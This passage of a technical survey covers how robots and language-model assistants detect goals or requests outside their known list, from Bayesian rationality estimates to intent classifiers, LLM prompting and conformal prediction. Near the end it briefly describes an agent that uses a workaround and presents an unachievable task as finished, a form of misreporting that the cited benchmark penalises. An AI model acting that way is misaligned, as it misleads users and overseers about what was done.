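This approach is still in use. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) also updates $\beta$ after each observed action, so that the robot guards against a wider range of movements when its confidence is low. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, run the inference 125 times a second for several people at once. In their example, a shop, the possible destinations are a finite list of grocery locations, so a customer looking for the toilet would show up only as a low $\beta$. A low $\beta$ is enough for a robot that only has to keep out of the customer's way, but a robot meant to help also has to find out what the customer wants.

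### Situational confidence in reward learning

Bobu and colleagues extended the idea from destinations to cost functions, and call the estimated $\beta$ "situational confidence". Let $b(\theta, \beta)$ be the robot's belief about the objective $\theta$ and $\beta$ before it observes a person's input $u$. The robot multiplies this belief by the likelihood of the input and rescales the result so that it sums to one (the sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to"):

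$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta, \beta) \propto P(u \mid \theta, \beta) \times b(\theta, \beta)$$

The robot raises an alarm if the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$. It can then stop and ask, or ignore the input. A flat distribution over objectives doesn't trigger the alarm by itself, because several objectives may all explain the input well.

For full demonstrations, the researchers calculated this on a grid of 19 weightings and 9 values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop from a shelf to a table. The robot had the three features from the earlier cup-moving example (efficiency, table and laptop).

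| What people had to do | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective with high confidence, for 10 of 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some people, high confidence that they wanted to avoid the laptop |
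| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a typical demonstration, but the right one from all 12 together |

The third row is a missed out-of-set goal. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so a listed objective explained them well. The fourth row shows the opposite risk, that people pursuing a goal in the robot's set can seem not to be. The robot's cost function added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal movement was to bring the cup straight down to the table and then slide it along. People lowered it gradually, which looked like noise.

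The laptop test also shows that a threshold that works for one demonstration may not work for a group. The most probable $\beta$ was about 100 for a good single demonstration but only about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. A threshold of 10 would accept the single demonstration and reject the group, although everyone was pursuing the same listed goal.

#### Physical corrections

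People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. The full calculation is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues use an approximation. The robot works out how the push $u$ would bend its planned path and change the features it knows about. It then finds the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed those features in the same way, and compares the two:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

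Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly people avoid effort in the model. With $k = 7$ and $\lambda = 1$, a push with a squared strength of 10 gives a $\hat\beta$ of 3.5 if the gentlest equivalent push has a squared strength of 9, and 0.39 if it has a squared strength of 1. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is efficient, whereas someone who turns the cup upright may also change its height a little, but with far more force than that change requires.

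The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which is higher if the push probably concerned a feature it knows. It then updates its objective by:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, w\, (\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

The term in brackets is the change in the features, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Ordinary methods always use $w = 1$, so they learn from every push, even one that was about something else.

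To calibrate $w$, the researchers told 12 more people which feature to correct and recorded single pushes from them. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot's model included that feature (p = 0.002). The researchers then compared the method with ordinary learning in a user study with another 12 participants. In the four tasks, the robot carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and its model either included or lacked the relevant feature. Each participant did every task twice with each method, for 192 runs in total.

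When the robot lacked the feature, the new method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), measured here as the difference in features between the robot's path and the desired path. The robot's weights also changed less. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method but did not feel that the robot understood them better, which makes sense because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing.

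The study probably overstates how well this would work for a wish nobody foresaw. Its calibration pushes included both corrections that the user study tested, since they concerned the cup's height, angle and distance from the person. A stricter study would calibrate on some missing features and test on others.

### A catch-all hypothesis

A simpler solution is to add "none of these" to the list and give it a prior and a likelihood. Take the earlier example of a person pursuing an unlisted goal D, whose actions have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 under the listed goals A, B and C. The catch-all hypothesis is that the person acts at random, so each of the five available actions has a probability of 0.2. If it has a prior of 1% and the listed goals have 33% each, its posterior after $n$ actions is:

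$$P(\text{none} \mid n) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.2^n}{0.01 \times 0.2^n + 0.33 \times (0.02^n + 0.01^n + 0.005^n)}$$

The last column of the table is for a person who is pursuing A and whose actions have probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 under the three goals.

| Actions observed | Catch-all, person pursuing D | A, person pursuing D | Catch-all, person pursuing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 49% | 0.4% |
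| 2 | 70% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 96% | 3% | <0.1% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | <0.1% |

With the catch-all, three actions are enough to tell apart these two people, whose posteriors were identical without it. The catch-all's exact prior matters little. Each of D's actions makes the catch-all ten times more probable relative to A, so cutting the prior from 1% to 0.1% delays the result by about one action.

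The likelihood matters much more. With 50 possible actions instead of five and the other numbers unchanged, random behaviour would also give each action a probability of 0.02. The catch-all would then never gain on A, and its posterior would level off at about 3%. A designer can change the result considerably just by dividing the same behaviour into finer actions.

Random behaviour also works poorly as a catch-all when the unlisted goal resembles a listed one. Suppose each of the person's actions has a probability of 0.3 under listed goal A. A fits poorly, because the actions of someone pursuing A would have a probability of 0.8. But random behaviour gives each action a probability of only 0.2, so every action cuts the catch-all's odds against A by a third, and the poor fit goes undetected.

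A shared beginning instead delays detection. If the first three steps for dumplings are also ideal for pancakes, with a probability of 0.8 each, the catch-all's odds fall by a factor of 64. It then takes four actions rather than two, each with a probability of 0.02 under pancakes, to make the catch-all more probable than pancakes. Forgetting old observations, as Fisac and colleagues do, would shorten this delay.

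A better catch-all would describe what people usually do in kitchens, whatever the dish. If it gave each action in the 0.3 example a probability of 0.35, it would overtake A, but only after 23 actions. It would also fit a clumsy cook's actions better than a model of random behaviour does, so it might raise more false alarms.

Estimating $\beta$ has much the same weakness. Any goal with $\beta = 0$ predicts random behaviour, so a grid that includes zero already contains the random catch-all. Behaviour that fits a listed goal moderately well will get a moderate $\beta$, and its departures from that goal will look like ordinary noise.

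### Predictive checks

A predictive check tests whether the observed behaviour would be surprising if the best listed goal were the true one, without needing a rival hypothesis. Suppose someone pursuing A takes the five available actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and D requires the last action every time. Someone pursuing A would take that action once with a probability of 2%, and twice in a row with a probability of 0.04%. The behaviour must be this surprising under every listed goal before the robot concludes that none of them fits.

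Such a check can detect some goals that a catch-all misses, but it depends on what the robot measures. Suppose someone pursuing A chooses among five actions, from best to worst, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and that a person with an unlisted goal always takes the second. After five choices, the total likelihood is unremarkable, since 28% of people pursuing A would produce one at least as low. But the chance that someone pursuing A would never have taken the best action is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. A tester should therefore check simple counts, such as how often the person takes the best action, as well as the total likelihood.

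Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. With a 5% threshold and 20 separate stretches of behaviour, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the model is perfect. The model is usually imperfect, as the example of people gradually lowering the cup shows, so it is safer to set the threshold using recordings of real people pursuing listed goals than to calculate it from the model.

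In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, a plan recognition paper, Masters and Sardina (2019) look for behaviour that is wasteful for every listed goal. In one of their examples, a cook heats the oven when the possible dishes are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, none of which needs an oven. They call this irrational, though the cook may be roasting something that isn't on the list.

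Masters and Sardina also show that the standard formula by Ramírez and Geffner can give a goal a higher probability after wasteful behaviour. In their example, an agent on a grid heads towards one of three goals, then walks in a loop and returns to the same square. The probability of the goal it first approached rises from 96.9% to 98.4% after one loop, and stays there however many more loops it makes. Their own formula lowers $\beta$ as the behaviour gets more wasteful, so the probabilities become more equal. An evaluator should look at their measure of rationality as well as the probabilities, since equal probabilities could also mean that the agent has been efficient but hasn't yet revealed which goal it is pursuing.

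### Shared control

In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick or keyboard while the robot infers the goal and adds its own movements. The person notices immediately if the robot has the wrong goal, because the arm pulls away from where they want it to go.

In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to grasp an object with a robot whose list of possible goals included only two other objects, which stood in front of the target and on either side of it. People rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 when they steered without help. None preferred this kind of assistance, and one complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" They could finish the task only because the researchers had capped the robot's share of control at 80%.

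The robot's confidence in each object combined how well the user's steering pointed towards the object with how close the arm was to it, and gave closeness more than twice the weight. These scores were not probabilities and did not have to sum to one. But the arm had to pass near both listed objects, so the robot's confidence in them stayed high. An absolute score therefore can't be relied on to show that no listed goal fits if it doesn't measure how well each goal explains the person's behaviour.

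#### Handing back control and learning the goal

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, use a better score. For each listed goal, they calculate how much cost the person has wasted so far compared with the best route to that goal. After $t$ time steps with $k$ dimensions of movement, the estimate is:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{tk}{2 \times \text{wasted cost}}$$

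This amounts to a predictive check. In their approximate model, an operator with rationality $\beta$ wastes $tk/2\beta$ on average, so $\hat\beta$ is the value of $\beta$ at which this average equals the observed waste. Dividing the waste by time matters because even a good operator wastes more as the task goes on.

The person's share of control is $1/\hat\beta$ for the most likely goal, capped at 100%. At $\hat\beta = 4$ the person has 25%, and at 1 or below they have full control. If $\hat\beta$ is below a threshold for every goal, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns a new cost function and adds it to the list. In one test, the researchers steered the arm efficiently towards an unlisted goal. The posterior for a wrong goal quickly reached 1, so a rule based on the posterior would have given the person no control. But $\hat\beta$ stayed low enough for the person to keep full control.

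Eleven people then tried the method on a simulated robot arm. With a listed goal, it helped about as much as a standard method. With an unlisted goal or an unknown pouring task, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with the standard method, and did about as well as with no help. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot reduced their effort on both, but not their error in reaching the new goal.

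The researchers also measured how smoothly the arm moved. The standard method scored best on this measure in the pouring task, even though it moved the arm to the wrong place and prevented people from pouring. An evaluation of shared control therefore needs to check whether people achieved what they wanted, because a robot that overrides them can still produce smooth movement and low effort.

#### Recognising familiar movements

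*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses no list of goals. Its robot learns to imitate the user's past movements, and a second model learns to distinguish those movements from distorted copies. When the user does something unfamiliar, the robot hands back control. It later retrains on the new movements, so it can help if the user repeats the task.

The researchers analysed a simple case in which the arm moves along a line, the user has always gone to one goal and now wants another at a distance $d$. If $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_H$ are the noise in the user's past and present inputs, and $s$ is the robot's average share of control, the final error should be at most about:

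$$s \times \frac{\sigma_D^2}{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_H^2} \times d$$

The share $s$ falls quickly as $d$ increases. With both noise levels at 1 metre, the limit is largest, at 12 centimetres, when the new goal is 1.4 metres from the old one, which is close enough to look familiar but far enough away for the mistake to matter. At 5 metres, the limit is only about a millimetre. Noisier present inputs reduce the error because they look less familiar. The same effect would presumably make the robot withdraw help from someone doing a familiar task badly.

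#### Building the list from the scene

Belsare and colleagues avoid the missing object in a different way. Their system uses a camera on the robot's wrist to find the objects on the table and list them anew. In the task with the hidden target, the camera system was significantly faster and took less effort than the robot with the incomplete list. It was nearly as fast as the other robot when that robot had a complete list. *GUIDER* (2026) similarly computes a probability distribution over the grasps feasible in the scene.

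This works well if people only want to pick things up. If someone wants to wipe the table or push a cup aside, their goal is again outside the set, but the system will still assign all its probability to grasps. A system that builds its own list therefore also needs a check on absolute fit.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | Typical delay | Main cause of false alarms | Main cause of misses |
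|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating $\beta$ | A cost function for each goal and a threshold | Longer if the first steps fit a listed goal | Clumsy people | A listed goal that fits by accident |
| Catch-all | A prior and a likelihood for unlisted behaviour | Two or three actions in the clearest case | Clumsy people | An unlisted goal that resembles a listed one |
| Predictive check | Ideally, recordings of people pursuing each listed goal | Depends on the measure | Repeated checks, or a model that expects too much | A measure that ignores the relevant difference |
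| Familiarity | Recordings of the user's earlier tasks | Can react to each input | A familiar task done in a new way | A new goal close to an old one |

A catch-all is the easiest method to add to an existing Bayesian recogniser, and a random one is a good baseline for the other methods. Estimating $\beta$ has the best support from studies with people. But these studies mostly report how the robot's response affected the user, so they provide little evidence about recall or false alarm rates. The closest figure to a false alarm rate comes from the laptop test by Bobu and colleagues, where 2 of 12 people with a listed goal (17%) did not produce high confidence. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 48%.

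The effect of a false alarm also varies. A quadcopter only takes a slightly longer path, whereas the robot arm in Zurek and colleagues' study would request five demonstrations of a task already on its list and then add a duplicate.

### A clumsy person or an unlisted goal?

One odd action is rarely enough to tell whether a person is clumsy or wants something that isn't listed. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator with a listed goal could appear to have a new one. Wasted cost is also an unreliable measure at first. In their approximate model, it typically varies by about 45% of its average for a person with a listed goal when $tk$ is 10, and by 10% when $tk$ is 200.

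There are other explanations besides noise. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) points out that an agent may look irrational because its behaviour would be optimal in a different environment. A cook who opens the wrong cupboard may believe the flour is there. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people choose, because both lower $\beta$.

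#### When the goal set can explain almost anything

A larger space of objectives makes it harder to detect that none of them fits. Suppose a person tosses a coin to answer 12 questions about which of two paths they prefer, and a robot looks for feature weights that fit every answer. If the questions are varied enough that none is redundant, a robot with three features can find such weights 3% of the time, while one with ten features can find them 99% of the time. The robot with ten features would therefore almost always mistake the random answers for those of a perfectly rational person.

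More data solves this problem, because the robot can fit the weights to some answers and test them on others. If the answers are random, its predictions will be right only half the time. For real preferences, the test questions should come from new scenes, so that a listed feature can't keep standing in for a missing one.

#### Observations that separate the two

Observing several similar situations helps distinguish an unlisted goal from random mistakes, because random mistakes vary. Suppose a clumsy cook takes a wrong action 30% of the time and is equally likely to take any of four wrong actions. The chance of four mistakes in four similar situations is 0.8%, but the chance of making the same mistake all four times is only 0.01%. Repeating the same deviation is therefore much better evidence of an unlisted goal than making the same number of different ones. It isn't proof, since the people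 who lowered the cup gradually also deviated consistently and had a listed goal.

Changing the scene can rule out some of the remaining explanations. In the cup experiment, avoiding the person's body looked like avoiding the laptop from one starting position but not from another. Moving the laptop while leaving the person in place would have distinguished the two objectives.

How the person responds to help can also indicate whether a listed goal fits. If the robot offers milk for pancakes, a clumsy cook who is making pancakes will probably take it, while a cook making dumplings will push it away. The robot must not count its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. Jonnavittula and colleagues therefore give their goal-inference model only the person's commands, not the robot's assistance.

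Asking the person is often the fastest way to find out. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to clumsy pancake-making and an unlisted dish, and each further action it sees favours the same one by 1.5 to 1. The robot would need to see eight actions to be 95% sure. If the cook answers truthfully 95% of the time, one answer to "Are you making pancakes?" would be enough.

The question has to allow for an answer outside the list. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker and colleagues, the robot told people in words which features it was unsure about and asked for demonstrations that address them. This recovered people's objectives better than random questions did, but the method covers only features the robot already has. A kitchen robot that asks "Pancakes or an omelette?" has the same limitation. It needs to offer "something else" as well, so that the cook making dumplings can answer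 correctly.

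## How to detect from language that a request is outside the list

Most detectors for out-of-scope requests give each request a score and reject it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The score usually comes from a classifier's probabilities or from the request's distance to known examples. A large language model can also answer "none of these" directly. Most of these methods work poorly on out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones, and some also fail to reject texts unrelated to the assistant.

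### Probability and energy scores

An intent classifier computes a number $z_y$ for each label $y$ and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

The simplest detector rejects request $x$ if the highest probability is below a threshold $T$. Only $T$ needs tuning, and a developer can do this without out-of-scope examples, for instance by choosing the value that accepts 95% of supported requests.

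Softmax has the same weakness as Bayes' rule, because its denominator includes only the listed labels. Suppose a banking assistant has three labels. It gives them scores of 4, 1 and 1 for one request, and 0, −3 and −3 for another. Softmax gives the top label a probability of 0.91 in both cases, although every score is lower for the second request.

Energy scores try to use the information that softmax discards. The energy of a request is:

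$$F(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{z_y}$$

This gives −4.1 for the first request and −0.1 for the second, so a detector that rejects high energies can tell them apart. However, *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to all of a request's numbers changes its energy but not the probabilities or the usual training losses. Training therefore doesn't set which energies count as high, and an energy threshold can work only if training happens to produce useful levels.

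Marín's solution is to add an empty answer whose energy is always zero, so that each option's energy can be compared with a fixed level. This is the language version of a catch-all hypothesis. Across eight tests, it made the correct decision in 69.7% of cases, against 61.3% for a softmax threshold. But a classifier with an ordinary extra "none" label reached 69.6% when trained on the same examples. Most of the gain came from training on lists with no right option, which the softmax classifier had not done.

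### Distance to known examples

A sentence encoder turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. A distance detector compares the new request's embedding $e$ with the embeddings $e_i$ of the training requests, and rejects the request if even the nearest one is too far away. With cosine distance, the score is:

$$d(x) = \min_i \left(1 - \frac{e \cdot e_i}{\|e\|\,\|e_i\|}\right)$$

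The developer has to choose an encoder and a threshold. Out-of-scope examples are optional.

Qian and colleagues lower a classifier's confidence by multiplying it by $1 - f(d)$, where $d$ is this distance. $f(d)$ equals $d$ when $d$ is at least 0.5 and is usually smaller than $d$ below that. A request with a confidence of 0.9 and a distance of 0.7 ends up at 0.27, above the product's default threshold of 0.2. At a distance of 0.8 it ends up at 0.18, and the assistant rejects it.

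The combined method caught 79% of out-of-scope requests, averaged over the test sets. Using the same detector for a separate yes-or-no decision caught 74%, and a threshold on confidence alone caught 65%. In-scope accuracy was 86% or 87% for all three methods. On messages from the three live chatbots in HINT3, the combined method caught only 55% of out-of-scope requests.

Distance works best when the topic is new. Marín compared an early version of the empty-answer method with a softmax classifier and a distance detector on three kinds of request. The table shows AUROC, for which 50% is chance:

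| Detector | Support tickets whose category was removed | CLINC150's out-of-scope requests | Film reviews and newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51% | 96% | 60% |
| Distance | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| Fixed empty answer | 73% | 99% | 61% |

The distance detector was perfect on film reviews and useless on tickets whose category was missing. This makes sense because those tickets are still support tickets and lie among the known examples. No detector did well on both kinds, so an assistant that receives both may need two scores.

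The released version of ZeroPoint has the opposite strengths and weaknesses from the early one. It separates unrelated texts almost perfectly (99%) but is at chance on tickets whose category is missing from the list (51%). Further training on 300 labelled tickets raised the 51% to 69%, so a modest amount of local data can help with requests that are close to the listed ones.

### Boundaries around each intent

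A single distance threshold treats all intents alike, although people may phrase one request in many ways and another in only a few. Boundary methods give each intent its own region. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* divides the training requests for each intent into two clusters and gives each cluster a centre $c$ and a radius:

$$r = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's requests to its centre. The score is the smallest value of $d(x, c)/r$ over all clusters. The detector rejects a request if the score exceeds 1, meaning the request is outside every region.

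The number of clusters and $\lambda$ need tuning. In principle, one can choose $\lambda$ without out-of-scope examples, but the researchers used some. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for two other datasets. If the distances follow a bell curve, $\lambda = 0.5$ puts 31% of a cluster's own training requests outside its boundary, and $\lambda = 1$ puts 16% outside.

Such tight boundaries probably explain some of the results. With three quarters of CLINC150's intents known, the method had an F1 score of 87.1% on out-of-scope requests, compared with 86.0% for DA-ADB, an older method that learns the size of each boundary during training. On known intents, it scored 66.3%, compared with 88.4% for DA-ADB. The paper attributes the weak results on known intents to its intent classifiers, but a detector that rejects many supported requests would have the same effect. A looser boundary would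 accept more out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones.

F1 scores in this literature also need to be compared with a baseline, the score for rejecting every request. If a share $p$ of the test requests is out of scope, that baseline is $2p/(1+p)$. On BANKING77 with a quarter of the intents known, $p$ is about 75%, so the baseline is 86%, and DA-ADB scored 87%. With three quarters of the intents known, DA-ADB scored only 69%, but the baseline is 40%. The paper attributes the general fall in scores to greater overlap between known and unknown intents, but the smaller share of out-of-scope requests is at least as plausible a cause.

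### DETER and other two-stage systems

A two-stage system proposes an answer in one step and decides whether to accept it in another. DETER (Zawbaa et al., 2024) was a prominent example before much of this work moved to language models.

DETER runs each request through two sentence encoders and joins the results into one list of 1,280 numbers. A small neural network then chooses among the known intents and an extra out-of-scope label. To train the extra label without collecting real out-of-scope requests, DETER mixes the embeddings $h_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$ of two requests with different intents:

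$$h_{\text{out}} = \theta\, h_\beta + (1 - \theta)\, h_\alpha$$

DETER uses two kinds of artificial examples. Mixtures, weighted by a random number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, lie between intents, where near requests might be. Sentences from a question-answering dataset represent distant requests. In the second stage, DETER also rejects any request whose highest probability is below 0.7. The developer has to tune this threshold and the number of artificial examples of each kind.

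With a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, DETER had an F1 score of 97.9% on out-of-scope requests, 11 points above DA-ADB. There are several reasons to doubt that comparison:

- The 1,200 CLINC150 requests in the test raise the score for rejecting everything from 86 to 90%. The scores for the older methods are nearly all the same as in the multi-cluster paper, which describes a different test, so they probably come from an earlier benchmark without these requests.
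- Much of the score depends on one encoder's earlier training on CLINC150, which may have included those requests. Without it, DETER scored 89.8%.
- The paper says that requests for unselected intents served as out-of-scope examples during training and validation. The test contains requests for the same intents, so they may not have been new to the system.

DETER's idea of making artificial outliers is still useful, but its published scores say little about near requests that nobody anticipated.

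### Language models with the list in the prompt

A language model needs no training on the labels. The developer puts the list in the prompt, adds an option such as "none of these", and lets the model choose. This method has no score formula and often no threshold, so the developer tunes the prompt's wording, label descriptions and examples instead.

Early results were poor. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) let ChatGPT answer "unknown" and varied the number of supported intents from 5 to 40, with 20 unsupported ones each time. Recall of unsupported intents fell from 73% to 32% as the number of supported intents grew. With 40 supported intents, giving the model five examples of each helped it tell them apart, raising in-scope accuracy from 67% to 87%, but barely helped it notice unsupported ones, with recall at 33%.

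Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, tested the effects of the number of labels and their breadth separately. They built a shopping dataset with 20 narrow intents and merged up to five of them into broader ones. Language models got worse at spotting out-of-scope requests when there were more labels or when the labels were broader, and their performance fell more than a small classifier's did. A broad label such as "product recommendation" presumably makes a model more likely to accept any request about products.

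They also tried a two-step method with Mistral 7B, a small open model. The model must first pick a supported intent and cannot reject the request. The system then compares the model's internal representation of the request with its representations of that intent's training examples, and rejects the request if they differ too much. On Curekart, the fitness-supplement chatbot in HINT3, recall rose from 38% to 78%, but in-scope accuracy fell from 86% to 74%.

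Other systems use a small classifier for easy requests and a language model for the rest. Zaera and colleagues pass a request to Llama 3.1 8B only if the small classifier is uncertain, along with its three most likely intents. Llama picks one of the three or rejects them all, so it can't choose the right intent if the classifier left it out. To train Llama without out-of-scope data, they paired each supported request with three wrong intents and made rejection the right answer. On data from their own deployed system, with every request sent to Llama, this training raised recall from 40% to 70% and in-scope accuracy from 77% to 86%. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) similarly combines BERT with larger models.

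Newer models can handle long lists. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 all 150 CLINC150 labels and an out-of-scope option, but no examples. They compared it with RoBERTa trained on the full dataset, including its out-of-scope training requests.

| System | Test | Labels | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Hidden intents | 5 | 96% | 73% |
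| ChatGPT | Hidden intents | 40 | 67% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B, one step | Curekart | 28 | 86% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B, two steps | Curekart | 28 | 74% | 78% |
| Small classifier with Llama 3.1 8B | Curekart | 28 | 83% | 74% |
| RoBERTa | CLINC150 | 150 | 96% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | CLINC150 | 150 | 89% | 86% |

Under the mixed-score formula, Haiku scores higher than RoBERTa once more than 20% of requests are out-of-scope. In CLINC150's test, 18% are, which is why the two had nearly equal overall scores. Haiku took about a second per request and cost 25 cents per 1,000 requests, while RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds per request on the researchers' own machine.

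#### Near requests are still hard

Marín's support tickets are a harder test than CLINC150, where many out-of-scope requests are far from any label. The results include models from autumn 2026. In one test of 300 tickets with eight or nine options, half the tickets had their correct category removed, and the models could answer "None of these". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made the correct decision for 21% of the tickets and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 19%. Answering "None of these" for every ticket would have scored 50%.

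Marín doesn't report recall separately, but these figures imply that Sol rejected at most 42% of the tickets with a missing category, and Opus at most 37%. These limits assume that all of their correct decisions were rejections. The categories may overlap, so some of the "wrong" answers could be reasonable. When the right category was listed, ZeroPoint found it for only about a quarter of tickets.

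The two models differ much more in their stated confidence. When a ticket's correct category was missing from the list, Sol assigned a wrong category with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 66% of cases, and Opus in 0.7%. On unrelated texts, the figures were 3% for Sol and 0% for Opus. A developer who wants to use stated confidence to detect requests outside the list therefore needs to test it on requests that are close to the listed categories.

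Choosing among software tools is a similar task. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, offered five small models a single tool that couldn't do what the user wanted. The models tried to use a random tool in less than 0.2% of cases, but this rose to 11 to 42% when the tool's inputs matched the kinds of information in the request. For example, a user asks whether a game is on sale for PlayStation, and the tool checks Nintendo prices by title and region. Replacing one of a tool's inputs with something the user hadn't mentioned cut errors by 58% for one model and 83% for another, so their decisions depended partly on whether the request supplied the tool's inputs.

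Larger models also make such mistakes. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models avoided irrelevant tools 80% of the time on a standard benchmark.

Some recent comparisons still barely test whether models can reject requests outside the list. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave 41 small open models the full list of labels. Average accuracy was 81% with 7 labels and 47% with CLINC150's 150. The study apparently left out most of the out-of-scope messages from the HINT3 chatbots' test sets, which have 253 to 459 messages instead of the original 397 to 991.

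### What forced-choice questions can show

Multiple-choice exams offer a controlled way to study rejection, because a tester can replace the correct answer with "none of the above" and change nothing else. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) tested 28 models with this option as the correct answer and as a wrong one. Both conditions are necessary because a model that tends to choose the option would do well when it is correct and badly when it is wrong.

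The study also shows why some questions are unsuitable for this test. If a medical question asks which of four needle sizes to use and the tester removes the right one, the next size may become the best choice. An intent list has the same problem when the right label is removed but another would still get the customer a useful answer.

People are also reluctant to reject every option. *WiCkeD* (2025) cites research in which exam takers avoided "none of the above" even when it was correct. But exam questions normally list the correct answer, and both people and models may have learned to expect it there. So exam results are evidence of how a test format affects rejection, but they can't predict an assistant's recall on real requests.

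### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

The detectors described so far return one answer or a rejection. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and chooses the threshold so that the set contains the right one at a stated rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that uses this method. A language model proposes several possible actions for a robot, and KnowNo adds "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option. If exactly one action passes the threshold, the robot carries it out, and if several pass, it asks a person for help.

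The developer sets the threshold using $N$ calibration requests labeled with their correct options. For an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$, the developer sorts the probabilities that the model gave to the correct options and takes the $k$-th lowest as the threshold, where $k$ is $\varepsilon(N+1)$ rounded down.

Suppose a kitchen robot has nine calibration requests, and the probabilities of the correct options were 0.12, 0.31, 0.52, 0.65, 0.77, 0.84, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96. For $\varepsilon = 20\%$, $k$ is 2, so the threshold is 0.31. The robot keeps every option with at least that probability:

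| Request | Flour | Milk | Not listed | Options kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flour, please" | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Flour | Hands over the flour |
| "I need more for the batter" | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 | Flour, milk | Asks which one |
| "Where's the rolling pin?" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Not listed | Asks for help |
| "Have you got cornflour?" | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.16 | Flour | Hands over the wrong ingredient |

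The set is guaranteed to contain the correct option at least 80% of the time. If the new request comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the probability assigned to its correct option is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions around the nine sorted values. The robot misses the correct option only if that probability falls in one of the two positions below 0.31.

The guaranteed 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new requests. The true rate for a particular threshold typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points with only nine calibration requests, and by about 2 with 400. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks, and a robot that always keeps every option would satisfy it.

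More importantly, the guarantee doesn't apply separately to listed and unlisted requests. Suppose the set contains the correct option for 85% of listed requests but only 35% of unlisted ones, like the cornflour request. If 10% of the calibration requests are unlisted, the overall rate is exactly 80%. If 40% of real requests are unlisted, it falls to 65%, even though the model and threshold haven't changed. The same thing happens if real users phrase their requests differently or want things closer to the listed options. A developer can reduce the risk by calibrating on recent real requests and checking coverage separately for unlisted ones.

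### What to do after detection

An assistant should ask a question when the user's wish is unclear, and say that it can't help when the wish is clear but unsupported. Qian and colleagues describe an assistant that offers the user several likely intents to choose from. This works for the batter request, but every intent offered for an unsupported request would be wrong, so the menu also needs a "something else" option.

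If nothing on the list fits, the assistant can explain what it can't do or pass the conversation to a person. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has a useful scoring rule for agents whose tools can't achieve the user's goal. The agent must acknowledge the gap and say that it can't complete the task. An agent that uses a workaround and presents the task as finished gets no credit.

Companies often judge assistants by containment, the share of conversations that are not handed to a human agent for quality reasons. Containment can rise when an assistant fails to detect an out-of-scope request, because a customer who gets a wrong answer and gives up may count as contained. Evaluations need to report it alongside out-of-scope recall.

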